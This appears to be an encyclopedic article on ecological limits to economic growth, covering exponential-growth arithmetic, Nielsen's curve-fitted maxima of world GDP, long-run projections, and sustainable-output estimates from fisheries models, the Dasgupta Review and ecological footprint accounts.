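# Ecological limits to economic growth and the long-run size of the world economy

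## World output, physical throughput and the arithmetic of growth

Ecological limits to economic growth are constraints on the size of the world economy set by finite supplies of energy and materials, and by the living world's limited capacity to renew itself and absorb waste. Economists, ecologists and physicists have argued for two centuries about how near such limits are and what would happen to output as the economy approached them. Much of the argument depends on two quantities that people often confuse. World output, or real GDP, is the market value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Throughput is the flow of energy and materials that an economy takes from nature and returns as waste and heat.

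The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), put world output in 2025 at $118 trillion at market exchange rates and $210 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), world energy supply passed 600 exajoules that year, which is an average of about 19 terawatts (trillion watts). Over the past 75 years, energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy grew 14-fold, so the world now produces more than twice as much output per unit of energy as it did in the early 1950s.

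The term "maximum" is also ambiguous when applied to the world economy. A predicted maximum is the highest point on a curve fitted to past data, and it follows from the equation chosen. A sustainable maximum is the highest output that people could maintain indefinitely, with the technology of the time, without running down the natural systems they depend on. A physical ceiling is a level that physical law or a finite supply makes impossible to exceed, whether or not approaching it would be safe. An economy can stay above its sustainable maximum for decades by drawing down stocks, a condition known as overshoot, and still be far below any physical ceiling.

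### How real GDP can rise on a fixed physical base

GDP is a sum of quantities multiplied by prices, so it is measured in dollars. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, illustrate the implications with an invented country, Simplexia, which uses a fixed area of land to make only housing and entertainment. Suppose Simplexia has 100 square metres of land, and each square metre yields either one square metre of housing or two hours of entertainment a year. Housing sells for $10 a square metre and entertainment for $10 an hour.

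| Simplexia's economy | Land for housing (m²) | Land for theatres (m²) | Housing (m²) | Entertainment (hours) | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 | $1,400 |
| After builders add a second storey | 60 | 40 | 120 | 80 | $2,000 |
| After 10 m² moves from housing to theatres instead | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $1,500 |

If all prices doubled, the starting economy's output would be worth $2,800 in current money, with no extra rooms or performances. Statisticians remove this effect by valuing the goods of different years at the same prices, and they call the result "real" output. The gains in the table are real. The second storey raises output because people get more from each square metre of land. Moving land to theatres raises output because a square metre yields $20 of entertainment, compared with $10 of housing.

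The example shows that GDP can rise while one physical input, land, stays constant, but a second storey still takes more brick, steel and fuel. For GDP to grow with no more matter or energy at all, builders would need to get the extra rooms from the same materials and fuel, or buyers would need to move their spending to things that use less of every input. The definition of GDP does not rule this out. Abbot and Malani also hold prices constant while the land changes use. In a real market, housing would become more expensive as it became scarcer, and at some point nobody would give up a bedroom for another play. How long such shifts can continue therefore depends on people's preferences as well as on what is technically possible.

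GDP also omits things that matter for a discussion of limits. It excludes unpaid work such as parents' care of their own children, and Abbot and Malani point out that current measures leave out external effects such as climate change. Statisticians do not subtract the oil that a country burns or the forest that it fells. GDP can therefore be high in a year when people deplete what later output depends on, and the figure alone does not show that depletion.

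### Exponential growth

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year grows exponentially. If people use *r*₀ of something per year today, and use grows at the rate *k*, then after *t* years annual use is

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ e^(*kt*).

A quantity that grows as e^(*kt*) doubles in a time of ln 2 / *k*, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, by the physicist Bartlett (1978), explains this rule for readers new to it. Tenfold growth takes ln 10 / *k*. At 2.3% a year, the doubling time is 30 years and the tenfold time is 100 years. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022), a physicist's short case against indefinite growth, uses 2.3% because it gives these round numbers. The rate also roughly matches the growth of world energy use over the past century.

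Small differences in growth rates matter a great deal over long periods. Growth of 1% a year multiplies a quantity by 2.7 over a century, while 3.4% multiplies it by about 30. World output grew by 3.4% in 2025 by the IMF's headline measure, and at that rate it would double in about 20 years. Weighted at market exchange rates, which give less weight to fast-growing poorer countries, growth was 2.9% and the doubling time is about 24 years. Energy is growing more slowly. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) that demand rose by 1.3% in 2025, while the Energy Institute estimated that supply rose by 1.7%. Although both estimates are respectable and cover the same year, they imply widely different doubling times of about 53 and 41 years.

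The same mathematics governs how long a finite stock lasts. Adding up use from now until year *T* gives (*r*₀/*k*)(e^(*kT*) − 1). Setting that total equal to the size of the stock, *R*, and solving for *T* gives Bartlett's "exponential expiration time":

*T* = (1/*k*) ln(*kR*/*r*₀ + 1).

The ratio *R*/*r*₀ is the number of years that the stock would last if use stayed at today's level. Since *R* appears inside a logarithm, making the stock larger helps surprisingly little. At 2.3% growth the formula gives these lifetimes:

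| Lifetime at today's rate of use (years) | Lifetime if use grows 2.3% a year (years) | Gain from the tenfold larger stock (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | |
| 1,000 | 138 | 86 |
| 10,000 | 237 | 98 |
| 100,000 | 337 | 100 |

Each tenfold increase in the stock adds at most ln 10 / *k* years, here 100, because annual use also grows tenfold over that period. Bartlett calculated how long oil would last if it made up the whole volume of the Earth. At the 1970 rate of consumption, it would last 410 billion years. If consumption grew at 7.04% a year, as world oil production had done from 1890 to 1970, it would last 342 years.

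These lifetimes rest on the artificial assumption, which Bartlett stated openly, that use grows at a constant rate until the last unit is gone and then drops to zero. He warned that the results "are not predictions of the future", and his example of American coal shows why. Production grew by 6.69% a year from 1860 to 1910. If that rate had continued, Bartlett calculated, the country would have exhausted its coal by about 1967 on the lower estimate of the supply and by about 1990 on the higher one. Production instead levelled off for some sixty years while oil and natural gas met the growth in demand. Growth in oil use has since slowed too, with world demand rising by only 0.7% in 2025, according to the IEA. The formula proves that a given rate of growth in the use of a finite stock must end, but not whether exhaustion or something else will end it.

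### Stocks, flows and sinks

Oil in the ground is a stock, a quantity that exists at a given moment and shrinks with use. A stock limits total use over time, but people can use it up quickly or slowly. Sunlight is a flow, a quantity per unit of time. Using it today leaves no less for tomorrow, but nobody can collect more of it than arrives. Murphy adds that people need mined materials to build the equipment that captures such flows, so an economy that runs on sunlight still depends on stocks.

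The time until growing use reaches a limit on a flow also depends on a logarithm. If the available flow is *F*, use reaches it after (1/*k*) ln(*F*/*r*₀) years, so a tenfold larger flow postpones that date by ln 10 / *k* years. Murphy calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year from its present 18 terawatts, in just over 400 years it would exceed all the solar power that strikes the Earth. He presents this as an absurd result and expects energy use to stop growing much sooner.

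Forests and fisheries combine the two kinds of limit, since a living stock produces a yearly flow of new growth. People can harvest that growth indefinitely, but if they take more, the stock shrinks and next year's growth may be smaller.

Sinks are places that absorb waste, such as the atmosphere, the oceans and the soil. Some can process a certain amount per day, as a river does with sewage. The Earth similarly gets rid of waste heat by radiating it to space, at a rate that rises with the planet's temperature. Other sinks fill up, as the atmosphere does with carbon dioxide. Part of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends largely on the accumulated total. The world added 41 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, according to the Energy Institute.

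The economic difference between a stock and a sink is at least as important as the physical one. Somebody usually owns a copper deposit, and when copper becomes scarce, its price rises and buyers look for alternatives. But nobody owns the atmosphere, and no price rises as it fills. Abbot and Malani, who put a good deal of trust in human adaptability, concede that the price of power does not include the cost of the warming caused by its waste heat, and that a government would have to add that cost with a tax. The argument that markets will deal with mineral depletion applies to a sink only if someone first puts a price on using it.

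### Population, income and energy

To connect output with energy use, Abbot and Malani start from an accounting identity:

*P* = *N* × *y* / *A*.

Here *P* is the power that humanity uses, meaning energy per unit of time, *N* is population, *y* is income per person and *A* is output per unit of energy, or energy productivity. (Energy intensity, a more common measure, is simply 1/*A*.) Population times income per person is world output, and dividing output by output per unit of energy leaves energy. For growth rates the multiplication turns into addition:

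growth of *P* = growth of *N* + growth of *y* − growth of *A*.

From 1965 to 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and energy productivity by 1.2%. Power use therefore grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.2 = 2.07% a year. Better energy productivity offset a little more than a third of the effect of output growth on power use.

The identity also implies that income can grow without any increase in power use. If energy productivity keeps improving by 1.2% a year and population is constant, income per person can grow by 1.2% a year, about 69% of its historical rate, and double every 58 years. If income per person instead keeps growing at its historical 1.73% a year, with population still constant, power use grows by 0.53% a year and takes more than 430 years to rise tenfold, compared with 111 years at its historical growth rate.

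A constant population is now a plausible assumption. Population growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, and United Nations demographers expect it to turn negative eventually. Abbot and Malani calculate that income could grow at its historical rate with no increase in power if the population shrank by 0.53% a year, though they do not recommend such a decline.

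These results depend heavily on the 1.2%. Abbot and Malani calculated it as the residual that makes the identity balance, without measuring it separately, and another table in their paper gives 1.89% for what should be nearly the same quantity. The lower figure looks right. A 14-fold rise in output on a sixfold rise in energy over 75 years implies that output per unit of energy grew by 1.1% a year, and Murphy, fitting a curve to energy intensity, also finds a decline of 1.1% a year. Single years are much less informative. Subtracting energy growth from output growth for 2025 gives 1.2% to 2.1%, depending on which of the estimates above one uses, and the IEA's *Energy Efficiency 2025* (2025) gives a preliminary figure of 1.8%, up from 1%.

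A more serious problem is that an identity holds whatever happens, so it cannot show what would happen if power use stopped growing. Productivity rose in the past while energy supply was expanding, and some of the gains may have depended on that expansion, for instance because growing industries buy new and more efficient machines sooner. But scarce energy might instead push people to economise faster than before. Abbot and Malani make their conclusion conditional on historical progress continuing.

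### From Malthus to *The Limits to Growth*

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun the food supply. Half a century later, John Stuart Mill expected growth to end in a stationary state, in which population and capital no longer increase. As Murphy observes, both men regarded growth as a phase and land as the ultimate resource, and neither foresaw what fossil fuels would make possible. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report to the Club of Rome, began the modern dispute. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated the world economy by computer for the report, and most of the runs ended in collapse before 2100.

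Physical use cannot keep growing on a finite planet, and those who stress limits focus on this constraint. Murphy expects output to stall soon after throughput does, probably well within a century, because people will always have to pay a substantial amount for food, energy and materials. Critics among economists focus on how fast people can get more output from a scarce input or replace it with another. Abbot and Malani accept that limits exist but deny that anyone has shown them to be close. In terms of the identity, both sides accept that *P* cannot grow forever, but they disagree about how far *A* can rise once *P* has stopped growing.

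## How a maximum is predicted from past growth rates

The simplest way to predict a maximum for world output ignores energy, materials and nature altogether. If the growth rate has been falling, an analyst can extend the fall until growth reaches zero and calculate how large the economy will be by then. Nielsen (2015), in *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth*, did this with World Bank figures for 1960 to 2014. He obtained one curve that peaks at $380 trillion, another that levels off at $216 trillion, and a third with no maximum at all. (These amounts are in 2005 dollars, in which world output in 2014 was $58 trillion.)

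### From a growth rate to a level of output

The growth rate *R* of output *S* is the rate at which output changes, divided by its size:

*R* = (1/*S*) d*S*/d*t*.

Annual growth rates fluctuate a lot, so Nielsen smoothed them by polynomial interpolation and then looked for a simple formula that followed the smoothed rate. Integrating the growth rate over time gives the logarithm of output, and therefore output itself.

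For the whole period from 1960 to 2014, his best fit was

*R* = 1/(*a* − *b* e^(−*rt*)),

with *a* = 39.40, *b* = 3.787 × 10⁴² and *r* = 0.04836. The value of *b* is enormous only because *t* is the calendar year. On this curve growth slows from 4.3% in 1970 to 2.7% in 2014, and as the exponential term dies away it settles at 1/*a*, or 2.54%. Integration gives

*S* = *C* exp[*t*/*a* + (1/*ra*) ln(*a* − *b* e^(−*rt*))].

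The logarithm inside the brackets approaches a constant, so in the long run output grows as e^(*t*/*a*) and doubles every 27.3 years. With Nielsen's value for the constant *C*, the formula gives his figure of $546 trillion for 2100.

To get a maximum, he replaced this formula with a straight line fitted to the smoothed rates from 1980 onwards:

*R* = *a* + *bt*, with *a* = 0.3895 and *b* = −0.0001805.

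Growth reaches zero when *t* = *a*/|*b*|, which is 2158. The line stands at 2.60% in 2014 and takes 144 years to fall to zero, so the triangle under it has an area of ½ × 144 × 0.026 = 1.87. That area is the total rise in the logarithm of output, so output grows by a factor of e^1.87, or about 6.5, and peaks at about $376 trillion. Nielsen gives $380 trillion here and $390 trillion in a companion paper, *Mathematics of Predicting Growth* (2015), from the same two coefficients. The small differences probably come from how he attached the curve to the data.

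Because the line continues below zero, the decline after 2158 mirrors the rise. Output falls to $325 trillion in 2200 and $62 trillion in 2300, almost its 2014 level. Nothing in the data points to such a decline, which results only from extending the straight line.

The third curve makes growth depend on the size of the economy instead of the date:

*R* = *a* + *bS*, with *a* = 0.03539 and *b* = −0.0001641,

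where *S* is in trillions of dollars. Growth now stops when *S* = *a*/|*b*|, which is $216 trillion. Writing *K* for this limit and *S*₀ for output in a starting year *t*₀, the solution is

*S* = *K* / [1 + (*K*/*S*₀ − 1) e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))].

This is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that biologists use to model populations in a confined space. Output grows almost exponentially while it is small compared with *K*. The yearly addition to output is largest when output reaches half of *K*, here $108 trillion in about 2042. The curve then flattens towards *K* but never reaches it.

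| How the growth rate behaves | Years fitted | Output in 2050 | Output in 2100 | Output in 2200 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles near 2.5% | 1960–2014 | 153 | 546 | 6,909 | None |
| Falls in a straight line with time | 1980–2014 | 132 | 280 | 325 | 380, in 2158 |
| Falls in a straight line with GDP | 1980–2014 | 125 | 192 | 215 | 216, never quite reached |

*World GDP in trillions of 2005 dollars, as Nielsen gives it.*

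Nielsen does not expect the economy to reach either maximum. He thinks the exponential curve is the most likely because it is based on the full record, but he considers it unsustainable. He would prefer the outcomes given by the two straight lines. If *b* were positive instead of negative, the growth rate would rise as the economy grew and the curve would go to infinity at a finite date, which is called hyperbolic growth.

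### How much the maximum depends on the fit

The two maxima are predicted from the same 35 years of data, using lines that fit the data about equally well. Putting GDP instead of time on the horizontal axis lowers the predicted maximum by $164 trillion.

The slope of the line matters even more. For a rate that falls with time, the peak is *S*₀ exp(*R*₀²/2|*b*|), where *R*₀ is the growth rate in the starting year, so the slope *b* is in the exponent. If growth had been falling half as fast from the same 2014 value, the peak would be about $2,400 trillion, in 2302, and if twice as fast, about $148 trillion, in 2086. The logistic limit is less sensitive, because it equals *S*₀ + *R*₀/|*b*|. Halving the slope moves it to $373 trillion, and doubling the slope moves it to $137 trillion.

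The data hardly determine the slope. Nielsen's line falls by only 0.6 percentage points between 1980 and 2014, while the annual rates in that period ranged from −1.3% to 4.7%. Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, which reproduces the World Bank series in 2015 dollars, makes it possible to repeat the exercise with unsmoothed rates. Ordinary least-squares lines through those rates, started from $58 trillion in 2014, give these results:

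| Years fitted | Yearly change in the growth rate (percentage points) | Predicted peak (2005 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–2014 | −0.043 | About $115 trillion, in 2070 |
| 1970–2014 | −0.018 | About $540 trillion, in 2171 |
| 1980–2014 | +0.012 | None |

The line over Nielsen's own window slopes slightly upwards, with a standard error (0.022) nearly twice the slope. The decade averages show no decline either. Growth was 3.0% in the 1980s, 2.8% in the 1990s, 3.0% in the 2000s and 3.2% in the 2010s. His line probably falls partly because of the smoothing, which can carry the faster growth of the 1970s into the early 1980s, and he also used an older edition of the data. The line for 1970–2014 has almost the same slope as his, but it gives growth of 2.8% in 2014 instead of 2.6%, and that difference alone raises the predicted peak by more than 40%.

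World economic growth slowed after the early 1970s, from an average of more than 5% a year in the 1960s. But only a steady decline in the growth rate leads to a maximum, not a single drop to about 3%.

### The curves against later data

In the Worldometer table, world output in 2023 was 1.28 times its 2014 level. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts growth at 2.9% in both 2024 and 2025, which brings the multiple to 1.35. For 2025, Nielsen's exponential curve gives 1.34, the projection in which the growth rate falls linearly with time gives 1.32, and the logistic curve gives 1.31. The world economy has therefore grown slightly faster than in all three projections, despite a 2.9% contraction in 2020.

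This is weak evidence for the exponential curve. After eleven years the highest and lowest of the three curves differ by about 2%, which is less than the output lost to the pandemic in one year. Changing the base year from 2005 to 2015 also changes each country's weight, which could shift the comparison by a similar amount. Even by 2050 the exponential curve will be only 22% above the logistic one. For 2026 the curves imply growth of 2.6%, 2.4% and 2.3%, while the World Bank forecasts 2.5%, followed by 2.8% in each of the next two years. The bank's January release, *Global Economy Shows Resilience Amid Historic Trade, Policy Uncertainty* (2026), gives some support for a slowdown, as it reports that the 2020s are on course to be the weakest decade for growth since the 1960s.

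Japan offers a longer test because its growth slowed earlier. In *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017), Nielsen fitted both kinds of straight line to Japanese growth rates, which had fallen fairly steadily from 1975 to 2007. The line falling with time predicted that output would peak at $5.47 trillion (in 2010 dollars) in 2006 and then decline. (His printed coefficients put the peak in 2000.) Growth instead came close to zero and then picked up, and output stayed near the logistic curve, which has a limit of $6.57 trillion.

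This is at best a partial success for the method, because one of the two curves failed and nobody could have known beforehand which it would be. Nielsen counts it as a success, though he also says that rival curves are indistinguishable for a long time and separate only near the maximum. He explains Japan's recovery by saying that governments avoid negative growth whenever they can. If so, policy affects the growth rate as it nears zero, and a line fitted to earlier decades cannot capture that effect.

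Others have fitted logistic curves to national economies with similar difficulties. *Global dynamics of GDP and trade* (2021) calculated a "predicted maximum value" of GDP for each of six countries, but the curve did not fit China's GDP consistently. *Logistic forecasting of GDP competitiveness* (2022) also found a closer fit for the United States than for China. A logistic curve far below its limit looks almost the same as an exponential one, so researchers can estimate the limit only from the slowdown in growth, and they have very little data for a country that has barely begun to slow.

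### What the limit means

Ecologists call the largest population that an environment can support its carrying capacity, and in their models it is often the upper limit of a logistic curve. Nielsen warns against treating the calculated limit of $216 trillion as the Earth's carrying capacity for economic activity. He writes that carrying capacity depends on ecological conditions and cannot be found by fitting GDP data. In the companion paper he adds that past growth may already have followed an unsafe path, in which case the economy could collapse before it reached the calculated limit.

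A maximum predicted from past growth rates can be higher or lower than what the living world could sustain, because the fitted coefficients *a* and *b* contain no information about forests, soils or the climate. Growth might slow because populations age or people choose more leisure, for example, which would put the predicted maximum below the sustainable one. Estimating the sustainable maximum requires evidence about nature itself.

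Nielsen also proposes a measure of whether an economy could become unmanageable before it meets any ecological limit. His "economic stress factor" is

*σ* = GDP(*t*) / GDP(*t*₀),

with 2000 as the reference year. It was 1.4 in 2014, and by 2100 it would reach 13.4 on the exponential curve, 6.9 on the line falling with time and 4.7 on the logistic curve. He interprets it as roughly the effort needed to produce a given output, and suggests that 13.4 might be impossible to cope with while a maximum of about 5.3 might be manageable.

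The factor is a ratio of two GDP values, and past growth does not support treating it as a measure of effort. World output in 2023 was 7.7 times its 1962 level, a higher "stress" than the 6.9 that Nielsen calls still high. Output per person roughly tripled over the same period, so if effort had risen in proportion to output, the average person would have worked about three times as hard in 2023 as in 1962. Instead, people produced more because they had better machines and methods.

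His annual increase in the factor is also easy to misread, because it expresses each year's growth as a share of output in 2000. On the exponential curve it reaches 33.6% in 2100, although the economy is then growing by only 2.5% a year.

Nielsen also makes an arithmetical error in his summary that leaves two multiples ten times too large. He writes that on the exponential curve output would be 4,237 times its 2014 level around 2250 and 15,075 times in 2300, but his own table gives $24,578 trillion and $87,435 trillion for those years, which are 424 and 1,508 times the 2014 level. In a later paper, *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017), he reuses the exponential curve and says that output in 2100 will be "around 12 times" its level in 2000, compared with 13.4 times in the earlier table. These discrepancies don't affect the derivations.

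### Standard projections to 2100

Economists who project output to 2100 usually project the things that produce output, country by country, and add up the results, rather than extending a curve for world GDP as a whole. The best-known projections of this kind belong to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the coming century that climate researchers use as common inputs. The storylines range from a fragmented world in which technology spreads slowly to one of rapid growth based on fossil fuels.

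For each country, modellers project population, education, employment, capital and productivity, and let poorer countries catch up with richer ones at a speed that suits the storyline. The range of results therefore reflects different assumptions, and nobody has attached probabilities to the five pathways. *SSP economic growth projections* (2023) updated the projections with new data and the effects of the pandemic, but then adjusted them to match the original incomes per person at the end of the century, to preserve the storylines.

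Different teams also get different results from the same storylines. An update by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis and the Vienna University of Economics and Business projected lower average incomes in all the scenarios than before (Crespo Cuaresma, 2024). The main reasons were weaker progress in education, slower productivity gains and slower catching up by poorer countries. These projections were also lower on average than those of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

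In the baseline of the OECD's *Global Long-Run Economic Scenarios* (2025), trend growth in OECD member countries and the G20 economies slows from about 3% after the pandemic to 1.5% by 2060. If world growth fell steadily from 3% in 2025 to 1.5% in 2060 and then stayed there, output in 2100 would be about four times its 2025 level. Nielsen's three curves give multiples of 6.8, 3.6 and 2.5 for the same period. A conventional projection can thus come close to his falling line without assuming that growth ever reaches zero. The OECD does, however, project that China's potential growth will turn negative in the early 2070s, which amounts to a peak in one large national economy.

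Existing studies generally agree that growth in output per person will keep slowing in the coming decades, according to Liu and McKibbin's *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*. The causes listed there are ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education. Projections agree fairly well for rich countries but differ considerably for developing regions.

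Two other methods express the uncertainty as probabilities. In expert surveys, economists give a range of growth rates and say how likely they think each one is. Statistical forecasts are based on how far growth has drifted over long periods in the past, on the assumption that it will drift similarly in future. Resources for the Future, an American research institute, combined the two methods in its projections. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) reports that the average US growth rate in these projections starts at 1.7% in 2021, stays near 1.5% from 2030 to 2100 and levels off at 1% after 2200, which is still exponential growth. The SSPs stop at 2100, so figures for later years depend heavily on how researchers extend them.

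None of these projections contains an ecological ceiling on world output, though some include particular environmental constraints. The OECD's model for the SSPs accounts for natural resource reserves, their extraction and the income they bring (Dellink 2024). Growth in the model can slow in a country whose oil runs out, but the world economy has no cap. The OECD's own long-run scenarios include output losses from climate change, calculated with a global damage curve. The six scenarios make different assumptions about the energy transition, its costs and the extent of the damage.

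*Prosperity within limits* (2026), a working paper from the World Inequality Lab, comes closer to including a limit. In its scenario, working hours halve by 2100 to about 1,000 a year per employed person, and spending shifts from material goods to services. Education, health and public services rise from 11% of all working hours to 43%. Both changes hold down material use, and the shorter hours also restrain GDP. The scenario assumes people will choose this restraint, and the model does not calculate the maximum output the Earth could support.

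## What output the living world can sustain

A sustainable maximum for the world economy depends on how fast the living world renews itself, and a single stock of fish is the easiest place to see how. Biologists often model such a stock with the same logistic equation that Nielsen fitted to GDP. If *S* is the weight of fish in the sea, the stock grows each year by

*G*(*S*) = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*).

Here *K* is the carrying capacity, and *r* is the stock's growth rate when fish are few and food is plentiful. A very small stock adds little because few fish are breeding, and a stock near *K* adds little because the fish compete for food. Growth peaks at *S* = *K*/2, where its derivative, *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*), equals zero. Growth at that point is *rK*/4, which fisheries scientists call the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that fishers could take every year forever.

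Suppose *K* is 1 million tonnes and *r* is 0.4, so that the maximum sustainable yield is 100,000 tonnes a year. If fishers start on an untouched stock and take 120,000 tonnes a year, the catch exceeds growth at every stock size, and solving the equation shows that the fish run out after 26 years. The annual catch stays the same until then, so someone looking only at catches would not see the decline.

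A smaller catch is not always safe either. The stock grows by 75,000 tonnes a year at two sizes, 250,000 and 750,000 tonnes. If fishers take 75,000 tonnes a year, a stock that starts above 250,000 tonnes moves towards 750,000 tonnes and stays there, but one that starts below 250,000 tonnes dies out.

### The impact inequality

The Dasgupta Review, a 2021 report on the economics of biodiversity for the British Treasury, applies this reasoning to the whole biosphere. Dasgupta (2024), in *Human Impact on the Biosphere*, a chapter from the book edition of the review, treats the world's ecosystems as one stock *S* with a yearly regeneration *G*(*S*). Against this he sets humanity's demand on nature, which includes both what people take (fish, timber, fresh water) and the waste that they leave for nature to absorb. Dividing world output *Ny* (population times income per person) by *α*, the efficiency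 with which people turn nature's goods and services into output, gives the demand. At present, Dasgupta argues,

*Ny*/*α* > *G*(*S*).

He calls this the impact inequality. While it holds, the stock shrinks each year by the difference between the two sides. Balance requires *Ny* = *αG*(*S*), so *αG*(*S*) is the sustainable GDP for a given technology and state of nature.

A hypothetical island produces only fish, from the stock described above, and sells the catch for $1,000 a tonne. With 500,000 tonnes of fish in the sea, its sustainable GDP is $100 million a year. If better processing doubled the value of each tonne, sustainable GDP would be $200 million. If overfishing cut the stock to 250,000 tonnes, sustainable GDP would be $75 million at the old price, and the islanders could rebuild the stock only by catching less than 75,000 tonnes a year for some years.

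Raising *α* for the whole world is hard because a gain in one place can cause a loss in another. In one of Dasgupta's examples, ranchers clear Amazon forest for cattle, which yields more food from the land but also more pollution. In another, solar panels reduce emissions, but companies often clear forests to mine minerals for the panels.

Dasgupta concludes that world output cannot grow forever because the biosphere is bounded. The inequality alone does not prove this. It limits *G*(*S*), but *αG*(*S*) has a limit only if efficiency, *α*, has one too. Even so, *Reflections on the Dasgupta Review* describes the Review's idea of limits to growth as an important departure from mainstream economics.

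### How fast efficiency would have to rise

The Global Footprint Network, a research organisation, estimates both sides of the inequality as areas. The ecological footprint is the area of productive land and sea needed to supply what people use and absorb their waste. Biocapacity is the productive area that exists. The network weights each type of land by its productivity. Marshes store ten times as much carbon as temperate forests, for example, so a square metre of marsh counts ten times as much for carbon storage. By these accounts, the footprint equalled biocapacity in about 1970 and was 1.7 times as large in 2019, which is why people often say that humanity uses 1.7 Earths.

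Suppose the ratio is 1.7 in 2025, GDP grows by 2.5% a year and governments want to restore balance by 2050. The ratio must then fall by ln 1.7 / 25, or 2.1% a year. Dasgupta, Dasgupta and Barrett (2021), in *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*, give the formula for the efficiency gain this requires:

growth of *α* = growth of GDP − growth of the ratio − growth of *G*.

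If regeneration stays constant, *α* must rise by 2.5 + 2.1 = 4.6% a year. At that rate, the world would get just over three times as much output from each unit of nature by 2050.

To judge whether that is feasible, one needs to know how fast *α* rose in the past, and the data on regeneration conflict. Dasgupta and colleagues estimate that *G* fell by 1.2% a year between 1992 and 2014. They took this rate from estimates of the value of the world's natural capital, which include minerals and fossil fuels, and assumed that regeneration fell in proportion. In the footprint accounts, however, regeneration has risen. Pseiridis (2023), in *Is the sustainable population less than 4B?*, reports that technology has increased global biocapacity by 15%, which is about 0.3% a year if spread over fifty years. With past GDP growth of 3.4% a year and a ratio rising by 1.1% a year, the formula gives these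 results:

| Trend in regeneration, past and future | Past growth of efficiency | Growth needed until 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1.2% a year | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Constant | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Rises by 0.3% a year | 2.0% | 4.3% |

In every row, efficiency has to grow 2.3 percentage points faster than before. The trend in *G* affects past and future equally and cancels out, so the disagreement about it does not affect this result as long as the trend continues. If efficiency kept improving at its past rate, reaching balance by 2050 would limit GDP growth to about 0.2% a year.

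Dasgupta and colleagues chose a much harder target, balance by 2030 with GDP growing at 3.4%, and found that efficiency would have to rise by 10% a year. Their figure is higher than the 5.8% in the table mostly because their deadline is earlier.

### The three maxima compared

The fishing island can also show how a sustainable maximum relates to a predicted maximum and a physical ceiling. An analyst who fits a logistic curve to past catches gets a predicted maximum. The fish stock sets a sustainable maximum of 100,000 tonnes a year. The physical ceiling is normally about 1 million tonnes, because fishers cannot land more fish than there are. Any of the three can be the lowest, depending on the circumstances:

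| Situation | Predicted maximum (tonnes a year) | Sustainable maximum of the fish stock | Physical ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people are leaving the trade and catches are levelling off | 60,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Catches are still growing quickly | 150,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The island must can its fish, and rain supplies water for only 40,000 tonnes | 150,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

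In the first situation, the island never reaches the limits of its fishery. In the second, its catch follows the curve past 100,000 tonnes, and the island is worse off later. In the third, a water shortage stops growth while fish are still plentiful, which nobody could predict from a curve fitted to earlier catches.

In the third case, however, the sustainable maximum of the island as a whole is also 40,000 tonnes, because nobody can maintain an output that is impossible to reach. A complete estimate of a sustainable maximum can equal the physical ceiling but never exceed it. The published estimates cover only some natural systems, so they can miss a lower ceiling elsewhere.

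Halloy, Chatzimpiros and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *The Physics of Sustainability*. Their "hard" limits come from physics, their "soft" limits come from practical problems such as access to a deposit, and their environmental limits are levels of damage beyond which the planet becomes less habitable for people.

If the footprint accounts are right, the world economy already produces more than the living world can sustain. All of Nielsen's curves lead to even higher output, and a ceiling such as the total sunlight reaching the Earth is far above today's energy use.

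### Published estimates of sustainable output and population

The simplest way to get a dollar figure is to assume that the footprint is proportional to GDP. Lianos (2026), in *Economics 200. The Economics of transition to a Steady State Economy*, puts biocapacity at 1.49 hectares per person (adjusted for productivity) and the footprint at 2.68. He multiplies world GDP of $114 trillion in 2025 by the ratio of the two and gets a sustainable GDP of about $64 trillion. He then divides by a desired income to find how many people the Earth could support, which is 1.31 billion at the average income of the European Union or 2.27 billion at that of Greece. These populations correspond to a GDP of $61 trillion rather than $64 trillion, and his abstract gives a sustainable population of 3.5 billion, so the figures are not entirely consistent.

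An earlier estimate used statistics instead of a simple proportion. In *Sustainable welfare and optimum population size* (2016), Lianos and Pseiridis sought a level of consumption that all future generations could enjoy. As Pseiridis explains, they estimated how ecological impact related to world output from 1961 to 2011, then looked for the output at which footprint would equal biocapacity. This was about $35 trillion at purchasing power parity in 2010 dollars, less than half of world output in 2011. It would be enough for 3.1 billion people at $11,000 each or 8 billion at $4,300. One probable reason for the low figure is that the data partly reflect the less efficient technology of earlier decades.

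It is also doubtful that the footprint is proportional to income. Dasgupta and colleagues fitted a curve to 136 countries and found that the footprint per person rises with income to the power of 0.41, so a country with twice the income has a footprint only a third larger. If the same relationship held for the world as incomes fell, reducing the footprint by a factor of 1.7 would require income to fall to 28% of its present level, rather than the 59% that proportionality implies. A pattern across countries need not apply to the world economy over time, but the choice of curve changes the sustainable level of income by a factor of two. The curve also implies that sharing the same total income more equally would increase the world's footprint, a result Dasgupta and colleagues call depressing.

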